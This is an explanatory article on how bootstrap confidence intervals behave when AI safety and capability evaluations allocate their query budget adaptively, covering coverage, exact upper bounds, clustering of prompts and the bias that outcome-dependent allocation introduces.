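# Bootstrap confidence intervals for AI evaluations whose test budget is allocated adaptively

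## What an adaptive evaluation estimates and what a confidence interval promises

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator sends prompts to a model, a grader marks each answer, and the evaluator publishes a summary, such as the share of answers that failed, with a margin of error. A common way to compute that margin is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. A computer resamples the collected data thousands of times and records how much the summary varies. The textbook justification for this method applies when the evaluator fixed the test plan before seeing any results. An evaluator with a limited number of queries may instead use early results to choose later prompts, favoring those where the model seems weakest or where the estimate is still rough. The textbook justification then no longer applies to the margin of error. How much harm this does depends on the rule for choosing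 prompts and on exactly what the evaluator wanted to know.

### Two sources of chance

An answer scores 1 if it fails, for instance by complying with a harmful request, and 0 if it passes, so the average score is the failure rate. The same prompt can produce both outcomes because a language model samples its text at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. At temperature zero, where a model should in principle always produce the same text, 5% to 12% still did.

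Some of that leftover variation comes from the grader. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with changing labels was 32% under one grading model and 27.3% under another. A failure rate therefore always applies to a particular grader and particular settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of choices, including which items to use, how to format and send the prompts, and how to score the answers. This guidance, from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and trials against their budget.

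Once the protocol is settled, prompt $i$ has some failure probability $p_i$. The headline number can still come out differently next time, because the model may answer the same prompts differently and because the evaluator may have drawn different prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. For $N$ prompts with $R$ runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of the average score as

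$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$ across prompts and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single answer. More runs per prompt shrink only the $\mu_w$ term. Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each. On average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance came from the choice of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model.

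### A fixed bank or a wider population

Which of these terms belongs in the margin of error depends on the target quantity, the number that the interval should contain. An evaluator may want the fixed-bank rate, which is the mean failure rate over the prompts in hand, $\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$. If the prompts represent a much larger set of similar prompts, the evaluator may instead want the population rate, which is the mean over that set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's report on the subject, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and warns that evaluators often fail to clarify which they mean.

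This omission can produce intervals of the wrong width. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all 495 runs of a model into a single proportion, as if the runs were independent, the interval was about half the correct width for the population rate and about twice the correct width for the fixed-bank rate. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which half the prompts always fail and half never do. The average over the bank is then exactly one half in every repetition, so it has no sampling error, but the usual formula for 100 prompts still gives a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

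People disagree about which target should be the default. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the population view early on, and Wang thinks the fixed bank is rarely the right target, because evaluators usually care about an underlying ability and only occasionally about the particular questions. Ye defends the fixed bank for comparing two models on the same problems or for auditing a closed collection of items. The fixed bank also has a practical advantage for adaptive testing, because the evaluator has the full list of items and picks from it. Prompts are often not a random draw from any population, as Zhou and colleagues concede about their own problems, which they took from a public website by recency. Claims about deployment do require the population rate, though, and estimating it from the bank requires assuming that the bank resembles the population. The choice of target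 is even harder in red-team evaluations, where testers search for prompts that break the model.

### Coverage and upper bounds

Suppose the evaluator uses the data to compute an interval $[L, U]$. Its coverage, $P(L \le \theta \le U)$, is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the target $\theta$. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose coverage is at least 95% whatever the true failure rates are, though any single reported interval either contains $\theta$ or does not.

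The meaning of a confidence interval depends on what counts as a repetition of the evaluation. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the model's result on each question as a fixed 0 or 1, so only the evaluator's random choice of questions varies between repetitions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also treats results as fixed, in a planned grid of 880 tasks with five runs per task. If an evaluator treats the answers as random too, which seems sensible for a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, each hypothetical repetition must also include fresh answers.

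A safety claim usually has the form "this model fails on at most 1% of these prompts". An estimate that is too low puts a model into use on a false assurance, which is worse than the time lost when the estimate is too high. The evaluator therefore wants a one-sided upper bound, a number $U$ with $P(\theta \le U) \ge 0.95$. A two-sided 95% interval is supposed to miss 2.5% of the time on each side, but the definition of two-sided coverage doesn't require this. If every miss is an interval that lies wholly below the true rate, two-sided coverage is still 95%, but the upper end fails 5% of the time, twice as often as the evaluator assumes.

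Clopper and Pearson (1934) gave an exact upper bound on the failure rate for $n$ independent answers with $E$ failures. The bound is the largest failure rate consistent with the record, meaning the rate $u$ at which a test would show $E$ or fewer failures with probability 5%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) turns it into a pass-or-fail rule, under which certification succeeds only when $u$ is no higher than the permitted rate. With zero failures the equation becomes $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, so $u$ is roughly $3/n$, and 100 answers without a failure support a bound of about 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events do not make the risk zero. The same equation gives sample sizes. A model that fails on 1% of prompts will get through 299 of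 them without a failure just under 5% of the time, so Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the minimum failure-free test for that rate at 299 prompts. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) arrives at about three billion runs.

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the answers are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution.

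### Letting results choose the next query

Suppose an evaluator has 100 queries for testing two categories of harmful request, role-play prompts and translated prompts. Each category is an arm, an option the evaluator can choose for the next query. The true failure rates are 20% for role-play and 10% for translation, and the target is their unweighted average, 15%. A fixed plan might give each category 50 queries. This evaluator instead tests each category ten times, then gives the remaining 80 queries to whichever produced more failures, tossing a coin if they tie. If role-play produces three failures and translation one, the final data contain 90 role-play queries and 10 translated ones.

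Ten queries give only a noisy estimate of a failure rate, so with these true rates the evaluator commits to translation in about 27% of repeated evaluations, leaving role-play with 10 queries and translation with 90. The pooled share of failures is near 19% after a commitment to role-play and near 11% after a commitment to translation. Neither is 15%, so the evaluator must compute a rate for each category and average the two. Even then, the number of queries behind each rate is itself a result of the experiment.

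Adaptive allocation picks the next arm $A_t$ by a rule that depends on the history $H_{t-1}$, which consists of all the arms and outcomes so far. The model then returns an outcome $Y_t$ that equals 1 with probability $p_{A_t}$. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that allocates tests this way across the stages of a dangerous multi-step task. Its choices and the moment it stops may depend on everything it has observed, but each new outcome is still drawn at the chosen stage's own success rate. Adaptive allocation therefore doesn't distort any single outcome, but it changes how many outcomes each arm contributes and makes those counts depend on the outcomes themselves.

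The example uses a rule called explore-then-commit. Like several related rules, it comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after a gambler seeking payouts from a row of slot machines. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces the problem and an early form of explore-then-commit to a 1952 paper by Robbins. An evaluator looking for weaknesses can use the gambler's rules by counting every failure as a payout.

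Upper-confidence-bound rules give each arm an index and test the arm with the highest index. The index is the arm's average so far plus a bonus, which *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) writes as $\sqrt{C/n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of tests of that arm and $C$ is on the order of the logarithm of the budget. With $C = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, role-play has an index of 0.98 and translation 0.78 after the first 20 queries of the example, so the next query goes to role-play. Five passes in a row would lower role-play's index to 0.75, and the next query would go to translation.

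Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, starts with a prior distribution for each arm's failure rate and updates it after every outcome. At each step it draws one rate per arm from the updated distributions and tests the arm with the highest draw. With a flat prior and the same 20 results, it would test role-play next about 84% of the time.

Epsilon-greedy is a cruder rule. As the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it, the rule usually tests the arm with the highest average, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random. With two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it tests the leading arm next with probability 0.95 and the other arm with probability 0.05. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that without random picks, a rule may never return to the best arm if the first test gives too low an estimate.

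Allocation by estimated variance instead sends queries to the arms whose averages are still uncertain, whether or not they fail often. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, with each prompt and response pair as an arm. Its basic rule sends the next query to the arm with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, the variance of one score divided by the number of scores so far, so the counts end up proportional to the variances. In the two-category example the variances are 0.16 and 0.09, so 100 queries would split 64 to 36. The rule is adaptive because an evaluator does not know the variances in advance and has to estimate them along the way.

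Adaptive allocation is attractive because it can save money. Wu and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 in API fees for one evaluation on HELM, a broad benchmark suite. Their adaptive method, Factorized Active Querying, matched the interval width of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer queries. They caution that heuristic error bars may fail when the evaluation is adaptive. Some savings don't require looking at any outcomes. Cheng and colleagues chose all 1,100 outputs of each evaluation in advance, repeating some tasks on purpose, and reduced interval width by a median of 30.6% relative to uniform sampling. They note that their coverage proof does not apply to repeats that an evaluator picks after seeing earlier results.

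### The question for the bootstrap

A bootstrap interval has its stated coverage if it contains the target quantity at the stated rate over many repetitions of the entire evaluation, including the allocation. The true failure rates, allocation rule, estimator and bootstrap procedure stay the same across repetitions. Each time, the rule starts from an empty history, the counts may differ, and the evaluator computes a new interval from the resulting data.

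The evaluator arrived at a split of 90 and 10 queries in this run because role-play failed three times in its first ten queries. In about a quarter of repetitions, the split would have been reversed. It would be easier to ask how the estimate would vary if every repetition used 90 and 10, but that describes an evaluator who had chosen the split beforehand.

A bootstrap can also miss its stated coverage for reasons unrelated to adaptivity. In Ye's simulations, where every problem received the same number of runs, a standard bootstrap for nonlinear summaries of the success rates fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 settings. The shortfall attributable to an allocation rule is therefore only the amount beyond that of the same bootstrap, for the same target, under a fixed plan.

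## How the pairs and residual bootstraps work under a fixed test plan

The bootstrap simulates repetitions of the evaluation by treating the sample as a population and drawing new samples from it, as Fox explains in *Bootstrapping Regression Models* (2002). This is useful only if the simulated repetitions vary as real ones would. The pairs bootstrap redraws whole records, each consisting of an arm and its outcome. The residual bootstrap keeps the original sequence of arms and redraws only the noise in the outcomes.

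### One table, resampled both ways

Suppose a fixed plan gives five queries each to the role-play and translated prompts from the earlier example, with these results:

| Category | Outcomes in order | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play (queries 1–5) | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 |
| Translation (queries 6–10) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

The target is again the unweighted average of the two category rates, so the estimate is 0.3. The pairs bootstrap goes as follows.

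1. Write every query as a record, such as (role-play, 1).
2. Draw ten records at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the estimate from the new data exactly as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and keep all the results.

Say the computer draws queries 4, 8, 2, 4, 9, 1, 6, 3, 10 and 2. Six of these draws are role-play records, and three of them are failures, a rate of 0.5. The other four are translation records, and one is a failure, a rate of 0.25. This resample's estimate is the average of the two rates, 0.375.

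The residual bootstrap starts from a fitted value for each query, which here is just the failure rate $\hat p_a$ of its category.

1. Subtract the fitted value from each outcome to get a residual. A role-play failure has residual 0.6 and a role-play pass −0.4. For translation the residuals are 0.8 and −0.2.
2. Keep queries 1 to 5 as role-play and 6 to 10 as translation. For each query, draw one residual at random from all ten, with replacement, and add it to that query's fitted value.
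3. Compute the estimate from these artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

If the five role-play queries draw the residuals 0.8, −0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.2, their average is 0.12 and the new role-play rate is 0.52. If the translation queries draw −0.4, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.2, the new translation rate is 0.12 and the estimate is 0.32. The first role-play query has an outcome of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which no real answer could score. This is harmless in itself because the method uses only averages, but it suggests a problem with pass-or-fail data.

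### From resampled estimates to an interval

Either method produces a long list of resampled estimates $\theta^*$ around the original estimate $\hat\theta$. There are several ways to turn this list into an interval, and they can give quite different answers for small samples. For a single failure rate, the intervals can be worked out by hand. Suppose one category has 20 queries and two failures, so $\hat\theta = 0.1$. Each of the 20 draws in a resample picks a failure with probability 0.1, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Its 2.5% and 97.5% points are 0 and 5 failures, which correspond to rates of 0 and 0.25.

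The percentile interval uses those two points directly and runs from 0 to 0.25.

The basic interval, also known as the pivot interval, assumes that $\theta^* - \hat\theta$ has about the same distribution as $\hat\theta - \theta$, the error of the real estimate. Writing $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ for the two points and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$[\,2\hat\theta - q_{0.975},\; 2\hat\theta - q_{0.025}\,],$$

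or −0.05 to 0.20 in the example. The long tail has switched sides. If resampled estimates sometimes land far above $\hat\theta$, then real estimates may land far above $\theta$, so the true rate could be well below the estimate. Measuring the resampled error from $\hat\theta$ is essential to this argument. Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping not under the null?*, show for hypothesis tests that redrawing from the data typically fails if the resampled statistic isn't centred on the observed estimate.

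The studentised interval also divides each error by a standard error $s^*$ computed from the same resample, $t^* = (\theta^* - \hat\theta)/s^*$. With $s$ as the standard error from the real data, the interval is

$$[\,\hat\theta - t^*_{0.975}\,s,\; \hat\theta - t^*_{0.025}\,s\,].$$

In theory, its coverage approaches 95% faster than that of the other two as the sample grows. But when failures are rare, it can produce an unusable interval. About 12% of the resamples in the example contain no failures, which makes $s^*$ zero and $t^*$ minus infinity, so the upper end of the interval is infinite. If the software drops those resamples, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.17.

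The exact Clopper–Pearson interval for two failures in 20 queries is 0.01 to 0.32. All the usable bootstrap intervals end well below 0.32. The percentile method also gives a lower one-sided upper bound than the exact method. Its bound is the 95% point of the resampled rates, which is 0.20, while the exact bound is 0.28.

### The textbook conditions

Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, proved that bootstrapping works in large samples for least squares estimates, which include category averages, under two models of the data. In the correlation model, each record is an independent draw from one joint distribution of arms and outcomes, and resampling pairs imitates this. In the regression model, the experimenter fixes the arms and only the errors are random, and resampling residuals imitates this.

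The pairs bootstrap therefore requires iid records. Some arms can have noisier outcomes than others, because every outcome stays attached to its arm. The ten records above are not strictly iid, since the plan fixed the number from each category at five. The resample worked out by hand had six and four, and about one resample in 500 would leave a category with no records at all. An evaluator can avoid this by resampling separately within each category, which keeps the counts at five and five. This remedy suits a plan that fixed the counts in advance. Counts that depend on the outcomes are a different problem, which the next section covers.

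Unlike the pairs bootstrap, the residual bootstrap assumes that the fitted mean has the correct form and that the errors are identically distributed, as the University of Virginia Library explains in *Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble*. The errors must be interchangeable because the method moves residuals from one query to another. Freedman and Peters (1984) describe the method as using the observed residuals in place of the unknown distribution of the errors.

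A separate average for each category satisfies the condition on the mean as long as each category's failure rate stays constant during the test. A model that makes the failure rate a straight-line function of prompt length might well violate it. The condition on the errors is harder to meet with pass-or-fail outcomes, because their variance is $p(1-p)$, which changes with the failure rate. Suppose a fixed plan tests two categories equally often, one with a true failure rate of 50% and the other 1%. Pooling the residuals gives both categories an error variance of about 0.13, although the true values are 0.25 and 0.01. The standard error is then 28% too small for the 50% category and more than three times its correct size for the 1% category.

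With equal counts, these mistakes cancel in the unweighted average of the two rates, so the interval for the headline number can be right even when the category intervals are wrong. Under a fixed plan, drawing each query's residual only from its own category corrects the category intervals. Adding a role-play residual to the role-play rate then gives back a role-play outcome, 0 or 1, so the residual bootstrap becomes identical to the pairs bootstrap with resampling inside each category.

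### When nothing fails

Suppose a model passes all 50 queries. Every record has outcome 0, so every resampled failure rate is 0, and the percentile and basic intervals are both [0, 0]. The residuals are also all 0, so the residual bootstrap gives the same intervals. The studentised interval requires dividing zero by zero. Drawing more resamples doesn't help. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, from the Clopper–Pearson equation, is 5.8%.

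This is a common outcome for a reasonably safe model. With a true failure rate of 1%, about 61% of 50-query evaluations end without a failure, and all of those produce an interval that excludes the true rate. The 95% percentile interval therefore covers the true rate only about 39% of the time, even though the plan was fixed and the answers were independent.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. Fifty answers with no failures then become 52 records with one failure, and the 95th percentile of the resampled failure rates is 3/52, or 5.8%. This nearly matches the exact bound, partly by luck, but in Anglin's simulations the two-sided version of this interval kept its coverage for samples as small as ten. Adding two of each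 was less reliable and sometimes did very badly at high success rates, so adding more artificial records is not a safe way to be cautious.

### Coverage in small samples

The problem also affects evaluations with a few failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which underlies the usual interval of an average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated the whole simulation five times. For the bootstrap they used 10,000 resamples per dataset, so too few resamples can't explain the results.

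Intervals from both the CLT formula and the percentile bootstrap contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. On a real mathematics contest with 15 questions, both methods also gave some models intervals of zero width.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a finer breakdown for the bootstrap. These simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with more weight on the extremes than in a uniform draw. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals by number of queries. BCa refines the percentile interval by shifting the two percentiles to correct for bias and skewness.

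| Interval | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

The studentised interval does worst, as the example with two failures would suggest. Neither it nor BCa can add information about failures that are missing from the sample. Anglin's results fit this explanation. At a success rate of 95% and 20 observations, the percentile interval had coverage of 66%. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of no failures in 20 queries, so the zero-width intervals account for nearly the whole shortfall.

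The misses also tend to make a system look safer than it is. Anglin found that when the percentile interval misses a high success rate, the interval usually lies entirely above the true rate, so the upper limit for the failure rate is too low.

The sample size a bootstrap interval needs depends on the failure rate. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the percentile interval's coverage rose from 85.5% at 15 queries to 94.9% at 80, much better than on the synthetic data with its extreme rates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a related bootstrap, which reweights items at random instead of redrawing them, and reports coverage within 0.6 percentage points of nominal from 500 items upward. But a model that fails once in a thousand queries will pass 500 in a row about 61% of the time, so 500 is still a small sample for it. The expected number of failures is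 therefore a better guide to whether a sample is large enough than the number of queries.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is computed at $\theta$ itself, so the interval has positive width even when nothing fails. The Bayesian interval starts from a flat prior. After $E$ failures in $n$ queries, the updated distribution for the failure rate is Beta$(1+E,\,1+n-E)$, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide for general use.

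Evaluators have a good reason to accept the extra width of Clopper–Pearson for a one-sided safety bound. With no failures in 50 queries, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.1% from Wilson and 5.8% from Clopper–Pearson. A model with a true failure rate of 5.2% would pass all 50 queries about 7% of the time, and the Wilson bound would then be too low. Wilson's average coverage is good, but an evaluator who promises at least 95% coverage for every possible failure rate needs the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

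These formulas apply to one rate at a time, so the bootstrap remains attractive for more complicated quantities, such as an average over categories with different numbers of queries. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 queries. The job-search company Indeed recommends the bootstrap as the best single tool in a 2026 engineering blog article, based on simulations with at least 100 inputs and a success rate of 70%. Both positions are consistent with the evidence, since a sample of 100 at that rate contains plenty of successes and failures.

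### Runs or prompts

So far each query has been a separate unit. When an evaluator sends the same prompt several times, the bootstrap can redraw individual answers, whole prompts, or both. It should redraw whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each, if the target is the population rate, and only the answers if the target is the fixed-bank rate.

Indeed compared five schemes for the population target. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. The table gives the results for 200 inputs, from 2,000 simulated evaluations with 5,000 resamples each. The iid bootstrap used one run per input, and the other schemes used five.

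| Scheme | What the computer redraws | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iid | Inputs, one run each | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Single-draw cluster | Inputs, then one of the five runs | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster | Inputs, with all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical | Inputs, then five runs within each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Mode-aggregate | Inputs, each reduced to its most common answer | 0.0% | 0.089 |

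Single-draw intervals are too wide because they describe an estimate based on one run per input, while the actual estimate averages five runs. The mode-aggregate scheme has a more basic problem, which is that it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote, so its interval is no use to someone who wants the accuracy of a single answer. With two possible labels and independent runs that are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right 78% of the time.

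The hierarchical scheme counts run-to-run noise twice. The run-to-run term in the earlier variance formula, $\mu_w/R$, is already part of the variation between prompt averages, so redrawing whole prompts reproduces it. Redrawing runs inside each prompt adds another $\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)\mu_w/R$. In Indeed's simulation, the intraclass correlation (the share of total variance due to differences between inputs) was only about 0.025. At that correlation, with five runs, the double counting should widen the interval by about 31%, which matches the difference between the reported widths.

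Indeed recommends the cluster scheme, starting with three to five runs per input. But the benefit of extra runs varies widely between models. Indeed compared two prompting styles on the mathematics questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Five runs per question cut the interval for the difference between the styles to 46% of its single-run width for Qwen 3 8B, but only to 97% for Gemma 3 12B, whose results hardly changed between runs.

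The cluster scheme also needs enough clusters. Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each, an accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Even with the artificial records added, the cluster bootstrap had coverage of only 91.7%. The hierarchical version reached 94.7% because its double counting happened to offset the shortfall caused by having only 20 people. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary. The hierarchical scheme can therefore be a reasonable precaution when there are few clusters, even though it doesn't describe the sampling correctly.

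For the fixed-bank target, the bootstrap keeps every prompt and resamples only the runs within each. With one run per prompt, this returns the original data every time, so the interval has zero width. With $R$ runs per prompt, the resampled variance is on average $(R-1)/R$ of the correct value, or half at two runs and 80% at five. Multiplying the variance by $R/(R-1)$ removes this bias.

### Clusters of related prompts

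Prompts can also depend on one another. A red team may write ten versions of the same jailbreak, and a benchmark may generate many problems from one template. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on others too, so ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated prompts.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this matters on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants with different details. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed nearly the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

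Resampling whole templates only partly solved the problem. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Qiu repeated the test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When 40 tasks came from eight repositories, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories had 91% coverage. Coverage fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is the same, so the interval has zero width, as it does after 50 queries without a failure.

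Information from outside the evaluation can fill the gap. If each source supplies $V$ problems and the intraclass correlation between them is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\rho}.$$

Qiu estimated $\rho = 0.74$ from separate pilot questions on GSM-Symbolic. With ten variants per template, this multiplies the standard error by 2.77, from 3.4 points under independence to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Widening the intervals in this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. But coverage with ten templates was only 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Evaluators use this kind of summary when they report whether any of several attack attempts gets through.

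The effect can also be modest. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (*What Proves You Wrong*, 2026) compared research proposals from four models across 200 groups of scientific papers, for 1,200 pairwise comparisons in total. Resampling the groups instead of the comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples with either method. But an evaluator checking whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit could easily reach a different answer with an interval 27% wider.

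Any grouping that explains some of the variation will make the formula fit, so a good fit doesn't prove that the grouping is the right unit. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. When each simulated evaluation drew whole groups at random, intervals that assume independent data had 58% coverage. When every evaluation had the same mix of groups, coverage was 99%, even though the groups differed just as much. The evaluator should resample whatever the test plan selected at random. For example, the evaluator should resample within role-play and translation if the plan always includes those categories, but should resample the attack styles themselves if the plan picks a few at random from a long list.

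Red-team prompts often come without labels showing which are related. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their text, and fit a Bayesian model that allows for dependence within the groups. On benchmarks of robustness to attack, this reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73%.

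## How adaptive allocation breaks the assumptions

The pairs bootstrap simulates independent draws of whole records, and the residual bootstrap simulates fresh noise on a fixed list of arms. An evaluator who allocates queries based on earlier outcomes collects data in neither way. The small explore-then-commit example from earlier shows exactly what changes. In that example, role-play prompts fail 20% of the time and translated prompts 10%, and the category that leads after ten queries each gets the remaining 80 queries.

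### Which parts of iid fail

The first assumption that adaptive allocation breaks is independence, because the category of query 21 depends on the first 20 outcomes. Before the evaluation starts, query 21 has a 27% chance of being a translated prompt, but once role-play leads by three failures to one, the chance is zero. The later outcomes also depend on each other. Queries 21 and 22 always go to the same category, so a failure on one makes it more likely that the category is role-play, and therefore that the other fails too.

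The records don't share one distribution either. If role-play goes first, query 1 fails with probability 20% and query 11 with probability 10%. Query 21 fails with probability 17.3%, a weighted average of the two. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that the outcomes each arm would produce can be iid across queries, but the observed outcomes are neither independent nor identically distributed, because earlier results determine which arm produces them.

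Unequal distributions alone do little harm, because a fixed plan with five queries per category has them too, and resampling within each category handles them. The more serious problem is that the query counts now depend on the results. If a fixed plan gave translation ten queries, that count would be no evidence of how the model did on them. Under adaptive allocation, it means that translation lost the comparison, probably because few of its ten prompts produced failures. Among evaluations in which translation ends with ten queries, its observed failure rate averages 7.1%, although the true rate is 10%. Holding the counts at their observed values is therefore harmless under a fixed plan, but under adaptive allocation it restricts the analysis to evaluations with unusual outcomes.

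Run counts can be unequal, or even random, without causing this problem. Cheng and colleagues randomly chose which tasks to repeat, then averaged within each task before averaging across tasks. The estimate stayed unbiased because a task's number of runs was unrelated to its results.

In extreme cases, an adaptive rule leaves some arms with no data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a greedy rule that allocates generations across a benchmark's prompts. On three benchmarks, the rule had sampled every prompt by the time the budget reached an average of two generations per prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, this took up to four per prompt because the rule kept sampling prompts whose results were still uncertain. Until a prompt is sampled, its contribution to the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

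### What survives

Adaptive allocation still leaves each new outcome undistorted. In the earlier notation,

$$E\left[\,Y_t - p_{A_t} \mid H_{t-1}, A_t\,\right] = 0,$$

so the gap between an outcome and its arm's failure rate averages zero whatever the history $H_{t-1}$. Errors with this property form a martingale difference sequence. They need not be independent, but nobody can predict from the past whether the next one will be positive or negative. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, build their analysis on this property after noting that adaptive data violate the independence on which most standard methods rely. The property does require a stable system. It would fail if the developer patched the model halfway through, or if the model remembered earlier prompts.

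Errors that average zero at every step also average zero in total. Let $N_a$ be the number of queries to arm $a$ and $S_a$ the number of failures among them. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that

$$E[S_a] = p_a\,E[N_a],$$

which extends a classical identity of Wald's to several arms. In the example, translation gets 31.7 queries on average and produces 3.17 failures on average, exactly 10%.

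An evaluator with a single dataset can't use this identity directly. The evaluator computes $\hat p_a = S_a/N_a$, and the average of that ratio over repeated evaluations is 8.1%. Hadad and colleagues trace the bias to the random denominator. The size of the bias follows in one step. Since $S_a = \hat p_a N_a$, the expected number of failures is $E[\hat p_a]E[N_a] + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_a, N_a)$. Setting this equal to $p_a E[N_a]$ and dividing gives the formula of Shin and colleagues:

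$$E[\hat p_a] - p_a = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_a, N_a)}{E[N_a]}.$$

If an arm tends to get more queries in the evaluations where its measured failure rate is high, the measured rate is too low on average.

### The bias under explore-then-commit

For explore-then-commit, the covariance has a concrete form. Let the budget be $T$ queries, with $m$ exploratory queries for each of $K$ arms. Chen, Gao and Xiong (2021), in *Debiasing Samples from Online Learning Using Bootstrap*, show that the bias of arm $k$ is

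$$-\frac{T-mK}{T-mK+m}\; E\!\left[(\tilde p_k - p_k)\,\mathbf 1\{k \text{ chosen}\}\right],$$

where $\tilde p_k$ is the arm's failure rate in the exploration phase and the indicator equals 1 if the rule commits to arm $k$. Their aim was to estimate this bias by simulating the experiment again and then subtract it.

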